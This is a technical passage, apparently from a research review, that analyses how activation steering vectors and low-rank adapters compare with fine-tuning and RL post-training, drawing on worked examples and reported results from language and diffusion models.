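Steering before the MLP changes h by Δh, so Δg = W_g Δh and Δu = W_u Δh. The output changes by about

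W_d [φ′(g) ⊙ u ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(g) ⊙ (W_u Δh)]

Fine-tuning leaves h alone and changes the three matrices, so Δg = ΔW_g h and Δu = ΔW_u h. The output changes by about

ΔW_d z + W_d [φ′(g) ⊙ u ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(g) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)]

The two bracketed expressions have the same form. The extra term, ΔW_d z, comes from the change to the MLP's last matrix and has no counterpart in the steering formula. ProFS edits only that matrix, so this term is its whole effect.

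It is less clear whether steering before the MLP could still produce the same output. To first order, a shift Δh changes the output by A(h)Δh, where A(h) is a matrix that depends on h. Adila and Cooper point out in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, an earlier account of the same work, that A(h) has W_d as its leftmost factor, so steering cannot produce a shift outside the column space of W_d. This rules out very little in current models, because W_d has several times as many columns as rows and its columns probably span the whole output space. If A(h) is invertible, the shift Δh = A(h)⁻¹ΔW_d z reproduces the extra term to first order. The bigger difficulty is that this Δh is a complicated function of h. It can also be very large when A(h) is close to singular, and the first-order expansion then no longer holds.

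For example, in a one-dimensional MLP with φ(g) = max(0, g) and all three weights equal to 1, the output is h² for positive h. Raising W_d from 1 to 1 + ε adds εh² to the output, while steering h by Δh adds 2hΔh + Δh². The two changes agree to first order if Δh = εh/2.

With h = 1 and ε = 0.1, the required shift is 0.05, and the outputs are 1.1 for the weight change and 1.1025 for steering. Halving ε reduces the discrepancy to about a quarter of its size, from 0.0025 to about 0.0006, as expected from first-order equivalence. With ε = 1, the discrepancy is 0.25. At h = 3 and ε = 0.1, the required shift is 0.15, so the constant vector of 0.05 that works well at h = 1 produces only a third of the required change.

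### What an adapter can read at each site

Steering after the MLP adds a shift directly to the MLP's output, so it can supply ΔW_d z if the adapter is able to compute it. ReFT, an earlier method that trains low-rank linear adapters, shows how this works. It replaces a vector y with

y + Rᵀ(Wy + b − Ry)

where R and W are trained matrices with r rows each and b is a trained vector. If y is the MLP's output, W_d z, the shift is

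Rᵀ(W − R)W_d z + Rᵀb

The adapter is exactly equivalent to a change to W_d of rank at most r, plus a constant vector. This equivalence holds for changes of any size because no nonlinear operation comes between W_d and the adapter.

Ferrao and colleagues prove a similar result for the layers after an adapter. If the adapter adds Bh to the residual stream, the next matrix W receives h + Bh, and W(h + Bh) = (W + WB)h. The adapter therefore has the same effect on W's output as adding the low-rank matrix WB to W, but every later matrix that reads the stream needs its own corresponding change.

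Adila and colleagues recommend placing adapters at the end of the block, after the skip connection has added the MLP's input back to its output. To compare sites they define an oracle shift,

Δh_oracle = h_fine-tuned − h_original

at each layer. Adding it to the original model's hidden state gives the fine-tuned model's hidden state by definition. Nobody would use this in practice, since computing it requires the fine-tuned model, but it provides a target for adapters.

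They argue that the target belongs at the end of the block because an adapter on the MLP's output misses whatever fine-tuning changes in the attention layer and along the skip connection. As evidence, they report that the norm of the MLP's output is only 40% to 70% of the norm of the block's output across the layers of a small Llama model. This is weak evidence because it compares the sizes of the outputs, not how much fine-tuning changed them. The norms of the parts also don't generally add up to the norm of their sum. If the skip term is (1, 0) and the MLP's output is (0, 1), each has 71% of the norm of their sum.

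A constant vector has the same effect whether it is added to the MLP's output or at the end of the block, except in models like Gemma that normalize the MLP's output. The same is true of any other shift that can be chosen freely. Adila and colleagues concede this in an appendix. The two sites differ only in the input an adapter receives. If h′ is the MLP's input, an adapter on the MLP's output receives MLP(h′), and an adapter at the end of the block receives h′ + MLP(h′). In the extreme case where W_d = 0, the first adapter's input is always zero, so it can only add a constant vector. The second adapter still receives h′, so the shift it adds can depend on h′.

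Reading the sum has a cost too, because a linear adapter can't always recover the MLP's output from it. Theorem 3.1 of their paper gives the size of the loss. For a set of tokens, let the columns of M be the MLP's outputs and the columns of S the skip terms. Suppose that a linear adapter A on the MLP's output produces the shifts AM. The best linear adapter A′ at the end of the block then has a relative squared error of

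min ‖A′(S + M) − AM‖_F² / ‖AM‖_F² = Σ σᵢ² sin²θᵢ / Σ σᵢ²

The σᵢ are the singular values of AM. Each has a right singular vector with one entry per token, and θᵢ is the angle between this vector and the nearest one that a linear function of the block's output can produce.

For example, suppose the width is 1, two tokens have skip terms 1 and −1, and the MLP computes max(0, h′). The MLP's outputs are 1 and 0, and the block's outputs are 2 and −1. If A = 1, the shifts to reproduce are (1, 0). The best A′ is 0.4, which gives shifts of (0.8, −0.4) and a relative squared error of 0.2.

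The match is exact for any data set with no more tokens than dimensions, provided the block's outputs are linearly independent, as with rank-one updates. On larger data sets, Adila and colleagues expect a good match when the skip term is small compared with the MLP's output, but their argument for making the change at the end of the block depends on the skip term being large. They report no measurements of the angles in a trained model, so how much an adapter loses by reading the sum is unknown.

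### What tuning can do that steering cannot, and the reverse

Even at the best site, a linear adapter and a weight change can compute different functions. Write a block as x + WF(x), where x is the skip term, F(x) is the MLP's hidden vector and W is its last matrix. Proposition 4.1 holds F fixed and compares three options:

Tuning W: x + (W + ΔW)F(x)

Adapter at the end of the block: (I + A)(x + WF(x))

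Both: (I + A)(x + (W + ΔW)F(x))

Tuning W leaves the skip term x as it was. The adapter multiplies x and WF(x) by the same matrix, so it cannot change one without the other. Together they can produce Bx + DF(x) for any matrix D and any invertible matrix B, by setting I + A = B and W + ΔW = B⁻¹D. (The published proof inverts B − I instead, which is a slip.)

Adila and colleagues illustrate this with F(x) = ReLU(x), or max(0, x), for a single number x. Suppose the original block computes x + ReLU(x) and the task requires 2x + ReLU(x).

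| | x = 2 | x = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original block | 4 | −2 |
| Target | 6 | −4 |
| Tuning, x + αReLU(x) | 2 + 2α | −2 |
| Adapter, β(x + ReLU(x)) | 4β | −2β |
| Both, with α = 0.5 and β = 2 | 6 | −4 |

Tuning the output weight has no effect at x = −2. The adapter would need β = 1.5 for the first input and β = 2 for the second. A constant vector also fails because it would have to add 2 in one case and subtract 2 in the other.

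The result depends on F being fixed. If training can also change the hidden layer, and that layer has a spare neuron, the MLP can learn to compute ReLU(−x). Since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), tuning can then rescale the skip term too. Real MLPs have several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and full fine-tuning also changes all the other layers. So the proposition is better read as a fact about one matrix in one block than as a limit on fine-tuning.

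### How close the adapters come to full fine-tuning

In the experiments the adapter at the end of each block computes

h → h + W₂φ(W₁h)

where W₁ compresses h to r numbers and W₂ maps them back to full width. In the linear version φ does nothing. Adila and colleagues trained linear adapters on six tasks: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), WinoGrande (filling a blank with one of two options), ARC-Challenge (science questions), GSM8K and AQuA (mathematical word problems), and ListOps (evaluating nested list expressions). The table gives the average difference in accuracy from full fine-tuning, in percentage points.

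| Method | Parameters trained | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.41–0.45% | −2.2 | −1.7 | +0.8 |
| ReFT, rank 8 | 0.04% | −6.5 | −10.9 | −4.7 |
| End-of-block adapter, rank 8 | 0.04% | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| End-of-block adapter, rank 1 | 0.005% | −2.8 | −1.5 | −2.4 |
| Constant vector in every block | 0.003% | −2.6 | −4.7 | −3.4 |

On average, the rank-8 adapter comes within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning, which is close for such a small adapter. (The abstract of the ICML 2026 version by Adila and colleagues gives 0.4% to 1.5%.) But gains and losses on different tasks cancel in these averages. On the small Llama model, the adapter was 2.0 points worse on BoolQ and 1.9 points better on WinoGrande, and the average absolute difference was about 1 point. WinoGrande is also uninformative for Gemma, which scored 51.4% after full fine-tuning,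 barely better than guessing, so almost any method could match it.

The constant vectors did worse than the rank-8 adapters on all three models in the table. The gap was largest on ListOps with Qwen, where the constant vectors reached 65.3%, the adapter 74.0% and full fine-tuning 77.1%. On Llama 3.1 8B the constant vectors averaged only 1.7 points below full fine-tuning. Trained constant vectors evidently achieve much of what full fine-tuning does on such tasks, although the combined shift they produce at the end of the network isn't constant. *First-Order Steering* (2026) instead gets a constant vector by averaging an input-dependent shift over a data set.

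The large advantage over ReFT is weaker evidence for the choice of site than it looks, because the two methods also differed in which tokens they changed. ReFT acted only on the last prompt token or on the first and last seven, while the end-of-block adapter apparently acted on every token. It is also unclear whether the sites differed, since Adila and Cooper describe ReFT as acting on the MLP's output, whereas the later paper describes it as acting on the residual stream. Adila and colleagues say that their results don't fully separate the effect of the site from the effect of intervening in every layer.

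The linear adapter's advantage over ReFT disappeared in another experiment. Adila and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions on about 52,000 examples, then had a judge compare its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate was 11.49% for full fine-tuning, 11.00% for the linear adapter and 10.96% for a ReFT adapter of the same size in every layer, with standard errors of about half a percentage point.

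The adapters also worked with reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model reached 84.3% with a linear adapter and 81.5% with LoRA. It started from only 10.2%, so some of the gain probably came from learning to finish answers in the expected format. None of the experiments used DPO or any other preference loss.

Adila and colleagues take the success of linear adapters as support for the first-order analysis. On WinoGrande, adding a nonlinearity made little difference for Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion parameters or more. This shows that the useful shift is roughly a linear function of h, but a linear function can produce very large shifts, so this result doesn't show that the changes are small enough for the expansion to hold. A direct test would halve a trained weight change and check whether the discrepancy between the two sides falls to about a quarter.

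It is also doubtful that the adapters imitate fine-tuning internally. Adila and Cooper found that the oracle shifts lay close to a low-dimensional subspace, but the best linear map from hidden states to oracle shifts often reproduced the fine-tuned model's output probabilities slightly worse than ReFT did. Linear adapters trained directly on a task still match fine-tuning's accuracy, but probably with different activation shifts. If so, the two methods are equivalent only in their behaviour on the training task.

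### Training weights and adapters together

If an adapter and a weight change can compute more together than either can alone, it makes sense to train both. Adila and colleagues found that doing this in the obvious way brought little improvement, and their gradient calculation suggests why. Let the columns of R be the errors (target minus output) for a set of training inputs, the columns of Y the block's outputs and the columns of F the MLP's hidden vectors. With a squared-error loss, the first updates are proportional to

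RYᵀ for the adapter

RFᵀ for the weights

Both updates are sums of the same errors, weighted by different inputs. If the two weightings are similar, both updates write to the same output directions. This need not happen in general, since F can be any function. But when Adila and colleagues compared the top 50 directions of the two updates at three layers of a Llama model, each direction closely aligned with its counterpart in the other update.

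To prevent this duplication they add an orthogonality constraint. LoRA's change to a matrix is BA, so its output always lies in the column space of B. If the columns of V are an orthonormal basis for that space, the constraint replaces the adapter's output matrix with

(I − VVᵀ)W₂

The constraint is a projection edit that stops the adapter from writing in any direction that LoRA uses. On 100 WinoGrande prompts, the cosine between the adapter's shift and LoRA's shift was high without the constraint and close to zero with it. The projection largely guarantees the near-zero result.

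The constraint prevents the kind of combination that motivated joint training. In the earlier example, computing 2x + ReLU(x) requires the adapter and the output weight to write to the same coordinate, which the constraint rules out. Any benefit must therefore come from something else, such as covering more output directions with the same number of parameters.

The measured benefit is small. The reported gain of up to 3.8% matches the result for Llama 3.2 1B on BoolQ, where constrained joint training scored 88.5% and rank-8 LoRA scored 84.7%. But rank-16 LoRA, which trains slightly more parameters than the joint method (0.90% versus 0.79%), scored 88.4%, as did joint training without the constraint. Across nine combinations of model and task, constrained joint training beat rank-16 LoRA five times, by at most 0.6 points, tied once, and lost three times, once by 5.0 points. The constrained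 version beat the unconstrained one in seven of the nine, so the constraint does seem to help joint training.

### Which attention matrices behave like steering

The expansion above covers only the MLP. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* makes a similar comparison for attention, in the simplified setting of linear attention, which omits the softmax. With x for the current token's vector and xⱼ for the tokens in the context, one head outputs

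W_O W_V C W_Kᵀ W_Q x, where C = Σ xⱼxⱼᵀ

Only C depends on the rest of the context. Adding a rank-one matrix vaᵀ to one of the four weight matrices shifts the output as follows.

| Changed matrix | Shift | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Output, W_O | v (aᵀ W_V C W_Kᵀ W_Q x) | always v |
| Value, W_V | W_O v (aᵀ C W_Kᵀ W_Q x) | always W_O v |
| Query, W_Q | W_O W_V C W_Kᵀ v (aᵀx) | varies with C |
| Key, W_K | W_O W_V C a (vᵀ W_Q x) | varies with C |

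Each expression in brackets is a single number. Rank-one updates to the output or value matrix therefore shift the residual stream along one fixed line, whatever the data. For query and key updates, the direction depends on C, so it changes with the context.

Suppose all four matrices are the identity and v, a and x are all (1, 1). If the context is the single token (1, 0), the value update gives a shift of (1, 1) and the query update gives (2, 0). If the context is (0, 1) instead, the value update still gives (1, 1), but the query update gives (0, 2), which is at right angles to its earlier shift.

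The number in brackets varies and can be zero or negative, so a change along a fixed line is not a constant shift. The same is true of the shared direction that Raina and colleagues measured.

The result for output and value matrices also holds for ordinary softmax attention with one head, since neither matrix affects the attention weights. With several heads, a rank-one update to the output matrix still changes the layer's output along one direction. A rank-one update to the heads' combined value matrix can change it along a different direction for each head, and the mix of these directions depends on the context.

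For queries and keys, the softmax makes the dependence on context more complicated. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, write the change in the score between tokens i and j as

(qᵢᵀΔkⱼ + Δqᵢᵀkⱼ + ΔqᵢᵀΔkⱼ) / √d

where q and k are the query and key vectors and d is their length. This depends on both tokens. The new attention weights must still sum to 1, so a query or key update can only redistribute attention among the values already in the context. If every key moves by the same vector, all the scores for a given query change equally and the output stays the same. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) gives a proof of this for image generators whose image tokens attend only to text, and shows that moving every value by the same vector does add a constant vector to the output. Steering the residual stream before an attention layer combines these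 effects, because, as *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) notes, the added vector changes queries, keys and values at once.

*Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* found that updates to the value and output matrices produced shifts of exactly rank one. Updates to the query and key matrices produced less concentrated shifts and required larger weight changes for comparable effects on behaviour. When all four matrices were trainable, the query and key updates contributed substantially, and their effect did not simply add to that of the value and output updates. How closely fine-tuning resembles steering may therefore depend partly on which matrices a developer trains.

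Jafari and colleagues used preference training to produce an effect that one constant vector could not. They trained low-rank adapters on all four attention matrices with the DPO loss, using data for many concepts and including the desired concept in the model's input. The same weights then steered the model towards concepts that were not in the training data, whereas a constant vector would push towards the same concept every time. On AxBench, which tests whether a model can work a given concept into its answers, Gemma 2 2B scored 1.51 out of 2 with the adapters and 1.05 with prompting.

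### How long the first gradient remains a good guide

A first-order match also becomes less reliable as training goes on. The comparison of ProFS with a single DPO step assumes, for example, that the first step is a reasonable guide to the whole run. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, study the relation between a task vector τ and the gradient of the loss L. In full-batch gradient descent, each epoch (one pass through the data) is a single step, so after one epoch

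τ = −η∇L(θ₀)

where θ₀ is the original weights and η the step size. This is exact, but it only restates the definition of gradient descent. After k epochs the task vector is −η times the sum of k gradients, each taken at a different point. Expanding the later gradients around θ₀ gives

τ ≈ −kη∇L(θ₀) + η² (k(k − 1)/2) H∇L(θ₀)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at θ₀. The correction grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, and it can change the direction of τ as well as its length.

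Suppose the loss is ½(10a² + b²) and both weights start at 1. The first gradient is (10, 1), so the first step changes weight a ten times as much as weight b. Training to zero loss lowers both weights by 1, so the task vector is (−1, −1). Its cosine with the first step is only 0.77.

The theorem that Zhou and colleagues prove for longer training concerns a different comparison. In task arithmetic, developers fine-tune a model separately on T tasks and add the resulting task vectors to the original weights, each multiplied by α. After one epoch this gives exactly the same weights as a single step of training on all the tasks jointly. After k epochs the two sets of weights differ by η²E plus smaller terms, where

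‖E‖ ≤ T (k(k − 1)/2) |αT + 1| H_max G_max

and H_max and G_max bound the curvature and the gradients. With one task and α = 1, separate and joint training are the same process, so the difference is zero no matter how long it lasts. The theorem therefore sets no limit on how far a single task vector can drift from the first gradient.

The bound applies only to feed-forward networks, and it is probably also very loose for deep ones, because H_max grows at least with the square of the product of the layers' largest stretching factors. If each of twelve layers can double the length of a vector, that product is 4,096. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, restates the bound with |αT − 1| in place of |αT + 1|. This looks like an error, because the difference would then vanish whenever α = 1/T, even for tasks with conflicting gradients.

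The experiments are more relevant to a single task. On seven image-classification benchmarks, the first epoch accounted for the largest share of the total gradient norm. The gradients of the first five epochs all had cosine similarities above 0.8 with the first epoch's gradient. Merging models after one epoch worked about as well as merging fully trained ones. Early training therefore seems to set much of the final direction on these tasks. But an epoch of ordinary training consists of many small-batch steps, so agreement between epochs doesn't mean that the gradient at the first step predicts the result.

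Zhou and colleagues did not test language models or preference losses, and there are reasons to expect a weaker match for DPO, including the optimizer. Crisostomi notes that momentum and adaptive step sizes break the cancellations in the proof. With AdamW, even the first step differs in direction from the gradient, because it moves every weight by about the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. If the entries are normally distributed, the cosine between that step and the gradient is about 0.80.

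Another reason is that the DPO loss reweights the preference pairs as training goes on. Once the model favours the preferred answer by a margin of 2 (the quantity inside σ in the loss), the pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12, while a pair with a margin of −2 has a weight of 0.88. The usual loss for image classification does something similar, so this alone might not be enough to make DPO behave differently. But the first gradient couldn't account for how much flipped labels hurt DPO on GPT-2, which suggests that the later steps matter. A test that takes little compute would be to calculate the DPO gradient over the whole data set before training and measure its cosine with the task vector at several points during the run.

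## How much of what training adds is the same for every input

Raina and colleagues believe that most of what preference training adds to a model is one constant shift. If so, a steering vector could replace the training. In the adapters of Adila and colleagues, however, the shift varies with the input. If it has to vary, a steering vector can supply only the constant part, and the methods correspond only partly.

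To test more directly whether a constant shift is enough, we can freeze the original model, find the best constant vectors to add to it, and measure how much of the gain from training they recover. Measuring the trained model's activation shifts can't settle the question, because they always vary somewhat between inputs and even a cosine of 0.95 doesn't show whether that variation matters for behaviour. A constant might also be enough even if the trained model does something more complicated. Existing tests for DPO mostly use an averaged vector at a single layer. The evidence for reinforcement learning (RL) is now much better.

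### Eight image and video models

The most thorough test uses image and video generators. A diffusion transformer starts from random noise and removes it over several dozen steps. At each step it predicts a velocity, the direction in which to change the noisy image. In RL, the model generates images, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring images more likely. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* suggests that a model can get better at drawing the words a user asks for even if the change to its activations doesn't depend on the prompt.

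The researchers took eight public models that other groups had tuned with RL. For each one, they froze the original model and added a vector to the output of every block. The vector is the same for every prompt, random seed and token of a given type, but it varies between blocks, between text and image tokens, between early and late steps, and between the two passes that many of these models make at each step, one with the prompt and one without. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, this gives 188 vectors with 288,768 numbers in total, 1.5% of the 18.8 million in the RL-trained LoRA.

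To fit the vectors, they minimized

E‖velocity of the steered model − velocity of the tuned model‖²

This objective does not include the reward, but they used the reward on separate validation prompts to choose when to stop. The table gives the share of the RL-tuned model's reward gain that the vectors recovered on test prompts. PickScore and the two versions of HPS estimate which images or videos people would prefer.

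| Original model | Weights tuned by RL | Reward | Mean vectors | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | LoRA | PickScore | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | LoRA, no KL penalty | PickScore | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | LoRA | Text rendering | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | LoRA | Correct objects | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | LoRA | PickScore | 64.7% | 90.0% |
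| FLUX.1-dev | All | HPSv2.1 | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| Wan2.1 (video) | LoRA | HPSv3 | 59.3% | 111.9% |
| Wan2.2 (video) | All | Visual puzzles | 60.8% | 89.8% |

The fitted vectors recovered at least 90% of the gain on all six image models. The share can exceed 100% because the vectors are fitted to match the tuned model's output, not its reward, and the remaining difference in output can happen to raise the reward. The video results are less certain. Of the six tuned video models evaluated, only these two had clearly improved on the reward, and the 95% interval for the puzzles runs from 76% to 106%.

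The vectors also fix mostly the same failures as RL. When the original model failed at text rendering and the tuned model succeeded, the steered model succeeded 75.3% of the time. The tuned model itself succeeded 71.6% of the time when it started from different noise. The side effects also match. Images from one PickScore model had 55% of the original colour variation, and images from the steered model had 54%.

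Random vectors of the same lengths as the fitted ones lowered PickScore by 4.7 points, whereas the fitted ones raised it by 1.4. A more informative control replaced the trained weight changes with random ones that altered the output by a roughly similar amount. For the PickScore model, vectors fitted to the random changes removed 44% of the squared difference in velocity, compared with 87% for vectors fitted to the trained changes. For the text-rendering model, the figures were 33% and 69%. A constant vector therefore can't imitate every weight change as well as it imitates the trained ones.

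A LoRA's shift can depend on the input, but a LoRA with as many parameters as the vectors had no detectable advantage over them on any of the RL-tuned models, and on Wan2.1 it recovered only 69.7% of the gain. A LoRA with 65 times as many parameters recovered about 98% of the PickScore gain, compared with 91% for the vectors, so letting the shift depend on the input may help, but not much.

This small gap seems to come from the fitting procedure. Vectors trained directly on the reward, starting from zero and without using the tuned model, reached 104.6% of the tuned model's gain on text rendering and 103.6% on PickScore. In pairwise comparisons, 25 raters preferred the resulting images to those from the original model 62% to 65% of the time, and were about evenly split between the resulting images and those from the tuned models. The tuned models were public checkpoints that more training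 might have improved, so these results show that a constant vector can match these checkpoints, but not that it is better than changing the weights.

### Why averaging can miss a constant that works

The mean vectors in the table are the usual closed-form estimate. To compute them, the researchers ran the original and tuned models on the same noisy images and averaged the difference between their activations at each block. These vectors work fairly well for the preference scores but badly for text rendering and correct objects. The fitted vectors, which have the same form and act at the same places, show that a good constant exists in these cases too, but averaging fails to find it.

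On PickScore, the mean vectors point in nearly the right direction but are too short. Stretching them to the lengths of the fitted vectors raises their gain from 0.95 to 1.23, compared with 1.42 for the fitted vectors. On text rendering, the mean vectors point in the wrong direction. The fitted vectors gain 0.325, but their component along the mean vectors gains only 0.078 by itself, while the perpendicular component gains 0.312.

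The perpendicular component can be short. One set of text-rendering vectors started at the mean vectors and still had a cosine of 0.97 with them after fitting, which makes the perpendicular component about 24% as long as the whole vector. The shifts that Raina and colleagues measured after DPO have a component at least that long perpendicular to their mean, so high cosines don't guarantee that the mean captures the effect on behaviour.

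The mean difference minimizes the error in the activations, whereas behaviour depends on the output. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, derive the best constant for matching a language model's output. For a context x, let Δ(x) be the shift at some layer that would best reproduce the tuned model's token probabilities. Let G(x) be a matrix that measures how strongly those probabilities respond to a shift in each direction. If the changes are small, the KL divergence between the tuned and the steered model is, up to a constant, about

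½ E[(v − Δ(x))ᵀ G(x) (v − Δ(x))]

Setting the derivative to zero gives

v = (E[G(x)])⁻¹ E[G(x)Δ(x)]

This is a mean weighted by sensitivity. Suppose one context needs a shift of 1 and has a sensitivity of 9, while another needs a shift of −1 and has a sensitivity of 1. The weighted mean is 0.8, and applying that shift to both contexts reduces the total weighted error from 10 to 3.6. The plain mean is 0, which would leave the error unchanged.

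If the sensitivity is the same for every context, the formula reduces to the plain mean of Δ(x). Even then, Δ(x) is the shift that the output calls for, which can differ from the shift observed in the tuned model. The share of the squared shift that the best constant explains is then

S / (1 + S)

where S is the squared size of the mean divided by the average squared deviation from it. Take the rank-one update from earlier, which shifts one input by (0, 1) and another by (0, 3). The best constant is (0, 2), S is 4, and the constant explains 80% of the squared shift even though both shifts point the same way. (This is not the same as 80% of the gain in test scores.)

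Averaging may also go wrong because the largest components of an activation are often not the useful ones. In the text-rendering vectors for Stable Diffusion's text tokens, the eight directions along which activations vary most accounted for 64% of the vectors' squared length. Keeping only these directions preserved 8% of the gain, and removing them did no harm. Cai and colleagues found that vectors trained for science questions had only 1% to 2% of their squared length in the tenth of directions along which activations vary most, compared with the 10% expected for random vectors.

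More than one constant works. Two text-rendering fits with different starting points achieved nearly the same gain, although their cosine similarity was only 0.33. On a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, Cai and colleagues trained eight sets of vectors in turn, each set orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The model scored 67.5% on science questions with the first set alone and 62.0% with the eighth alone.

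### How one vector affects different prompts differently

A constant vector contains no information about which words a user wants in an image, so that information has to come from the frozen model. Later MLPs help supply it because they respond differently to different inputs.

Attention can do something more useful. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, image tokens attend to text and image tokens together. Suppose that an image token places a share m of its attention on the text, and that steering adds the same vector δ to the key of every text token. If q is the image token's query and d is its length, the new share m′ satisfies

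m′/(1 − m′) = exp(qᵀδ/√d) × m/(1 − m)

If m = 0.5 and the exponent is 1, the share rises to 0.73. For another image token, whose query makes the exponent −1, the share falls to 0.27. The same vector makes one part of the image depend more on the prompt and another part less. The formula is exact only when every text key moves by the same amount. Normalization in the frozen model generally makes the real shifts differ between tokens, which is another reason the effect varies.

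The video model Wan2.1 provides a check on this account because in some of its attention layers, image tokens attend only to text. In those layers, adding the same vector to every key does not change the attention weights. A constant added only to the input of the key matrices recovered about 1% of the HPSv3 gain, while a constant added to the layers' whole text input, which also changes the values, recovered 95%.

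In Stable Diffusion, the researchers then tested how much of the effect of steering passes through the text. In the steered model, they replaced the text keys and values that the image tokens attend to with those from the unsteered model, and changed nothing else. Only 20.5% of the text-rendering gain and 10.5% of the PickScore gain remained. The same replacement in the RL-tuned models left 26.4% and 24.5%, so the effect of training also passes largely through the text.

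Next, they replaced the tuned text-rendering model's text keys and values with those of the steered model. The tuned model kept 95.2% of its gain, compared with only 44.0% when the keys and values came from the PickScore vectors. For text rendering, at least, the vectors and the RL training make largely interchangeable changes to the same part of the computation. This is much better evidence of an internal match than similar scores or a high cosine similarity.

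Steering a language model normally acts on every token, so a uniform shift of the keys would also cancel. But the steering vector also changes the queries and passes through the MLPs, so a constant vector can still have prompt-specific effects if it is added early enough for later layers to process it.

### Mathematics with one vector per layer

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained language models to solve mathematics problems by changing only one vector per layer. Each vector is added at the end of its block and is the same for every token. During training, the model writes several solutions to each problem. A solution earns a reward if its final answer is correct and in the required box, and training makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely. For comparison, they also trained all the weights with the same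 method.

The table gives average scores on six benchmarks, which range from school competition problems to olympiad questions.

| Model | Original | Vectors only | All weights | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.3% | 23.2% | 22.7% | 102% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.2% | 36.4% | 37.1% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 26.1% | 42.3% | 41.3% | 107% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 18.1% | 33.9% | 33.6% | 102% |
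| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 24.8% | 43.3% | 43.5% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 21.7% | 26.1% | 26.1% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% | 9.1% | 11.5% | 68% |

The vectors match full training on six of the seven models. For the 14B model, they contain 245,000 numbers, compared with 14.7 billion weights. Training only the vectors saves memory and the time spent copying new weights between machines, but the model must still generate all the practice solutions.

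Some of the gain is probably just a matter of formatting. A model that goes from 0.3% to 23% was likely failing to put its answers in the box, and adding a constant vector that favors the right format would fix that. The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, also started very low, but vectors recovered only about two thirds of its gain. The researchers don't explain why.

### What a single vector does

A later study, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026), trained a vector at one layer at a time. On Qwen2.5 Math 7B, the best single layers reached about 40%, compared with 42.9% for vectors in every layer and 43.8% for full training. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the best layer reached 24.7%, compared with 25.8% for vectors in every layer and 26.4% for full training.

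These comparisons depend heavily on the baseline. The original Qwen model scored 24.8% when it always chose the most likely token, but only 14.3% when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities, as the trained models did. Part of the gain from RL therefore comes from reducing the harm done by random sampling.

The last layer is the easiest to interpret because only the unembedding follows it. Adding a vector there raised Qwen's score from 14.3% to 29.4%, about half of the gain from full training. The vector mainly made the model start its answer with "To". Appending "To" to every prompt improved the original model by 10 to 11 points, over a third of the gain from full training. In Llama, the corresponding word was "Step", and the effect was smaller.

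Vectors in the middle of the network did better and must work in some other way. The researchers tracked the shift from each vector as it passed through later layers of Qwen. At the next layer, the shifts for individual tokens still had cosines of at least 0.8 with their average. The cosines then fell, in some cases to little more than 0.3, before rising again near the output. A constant added in an early layer can therefore produce shifts that vary widely between tokens in later layers. Because the cosines rise again near the output, measuring them only at the final layer can hide a good deal of variation in the middle of the network.

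The frozen model still got most of the benefit of the constant vector in the second-to-last layer when the vector bypassed the final attention layer and went straight into the MLP. The vector made "To" more likely at the start of the answer. Later in the answer, it also made words such as "calculations" more likely in place of "solution", which may discourage the model from finishing too soon.

### Where constants fall short

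Cai and colleagues looked for the limits of constant vectors in five language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They tuned each model with RL on mathematics, science questions, programming or instruction following. They then froze the original model, put one vector in each of layers 5 to 20, and trained the vectors to imitate the tuned model. The vectors recovered over 85% of the RL gain on most tasks. Training on answers from the steered model and training on answers from the tuned model gave similar results.

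Single vectors near the output did much worse, although weight changes at the same layers still worked. One explanation is that late vectors tend to make words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively" more likely, which helps only at some points in an argument. The earlier yes-or-no example has the same problem at the final hidden state, but adding a constant in an earlier layer may avoid it because later layers can turn it into different shifts for different inputs.

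To test this explanation, they let the vector's strength depend on the current hidden state while keeping its direction fixed. This improved the results at all four late layers they tried, but adding the same number of parameters that didn't depend on the input did not improve them.

Steered models also did substantially worse, and sometimes broke down, when the constant vectors were trained to imitate a teacher that RL had not produced, rather than the same model after RL. A related comparison used training answers from sources increasingly unlike the student, including long solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and other large models. Full training, LoRA and vectors did about equally well when the source was similar to the student, but when it was very different, full training did best and vectors did worst.

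The image experiments show a similar limit. DreamBooth, a form of supervised fine-tuning, teaches an image generator a new subject from a few pictures. For six invented people, constant vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in facial similarity, while a LoRA of the same size recovered 81% to 91%. With the vectors, the generator captured a person's general appearance but often drew a different face. For four public DreamBooth models, the shares recovered were 73% to 95% for the vectors and 94% to 100% for the LoRA.

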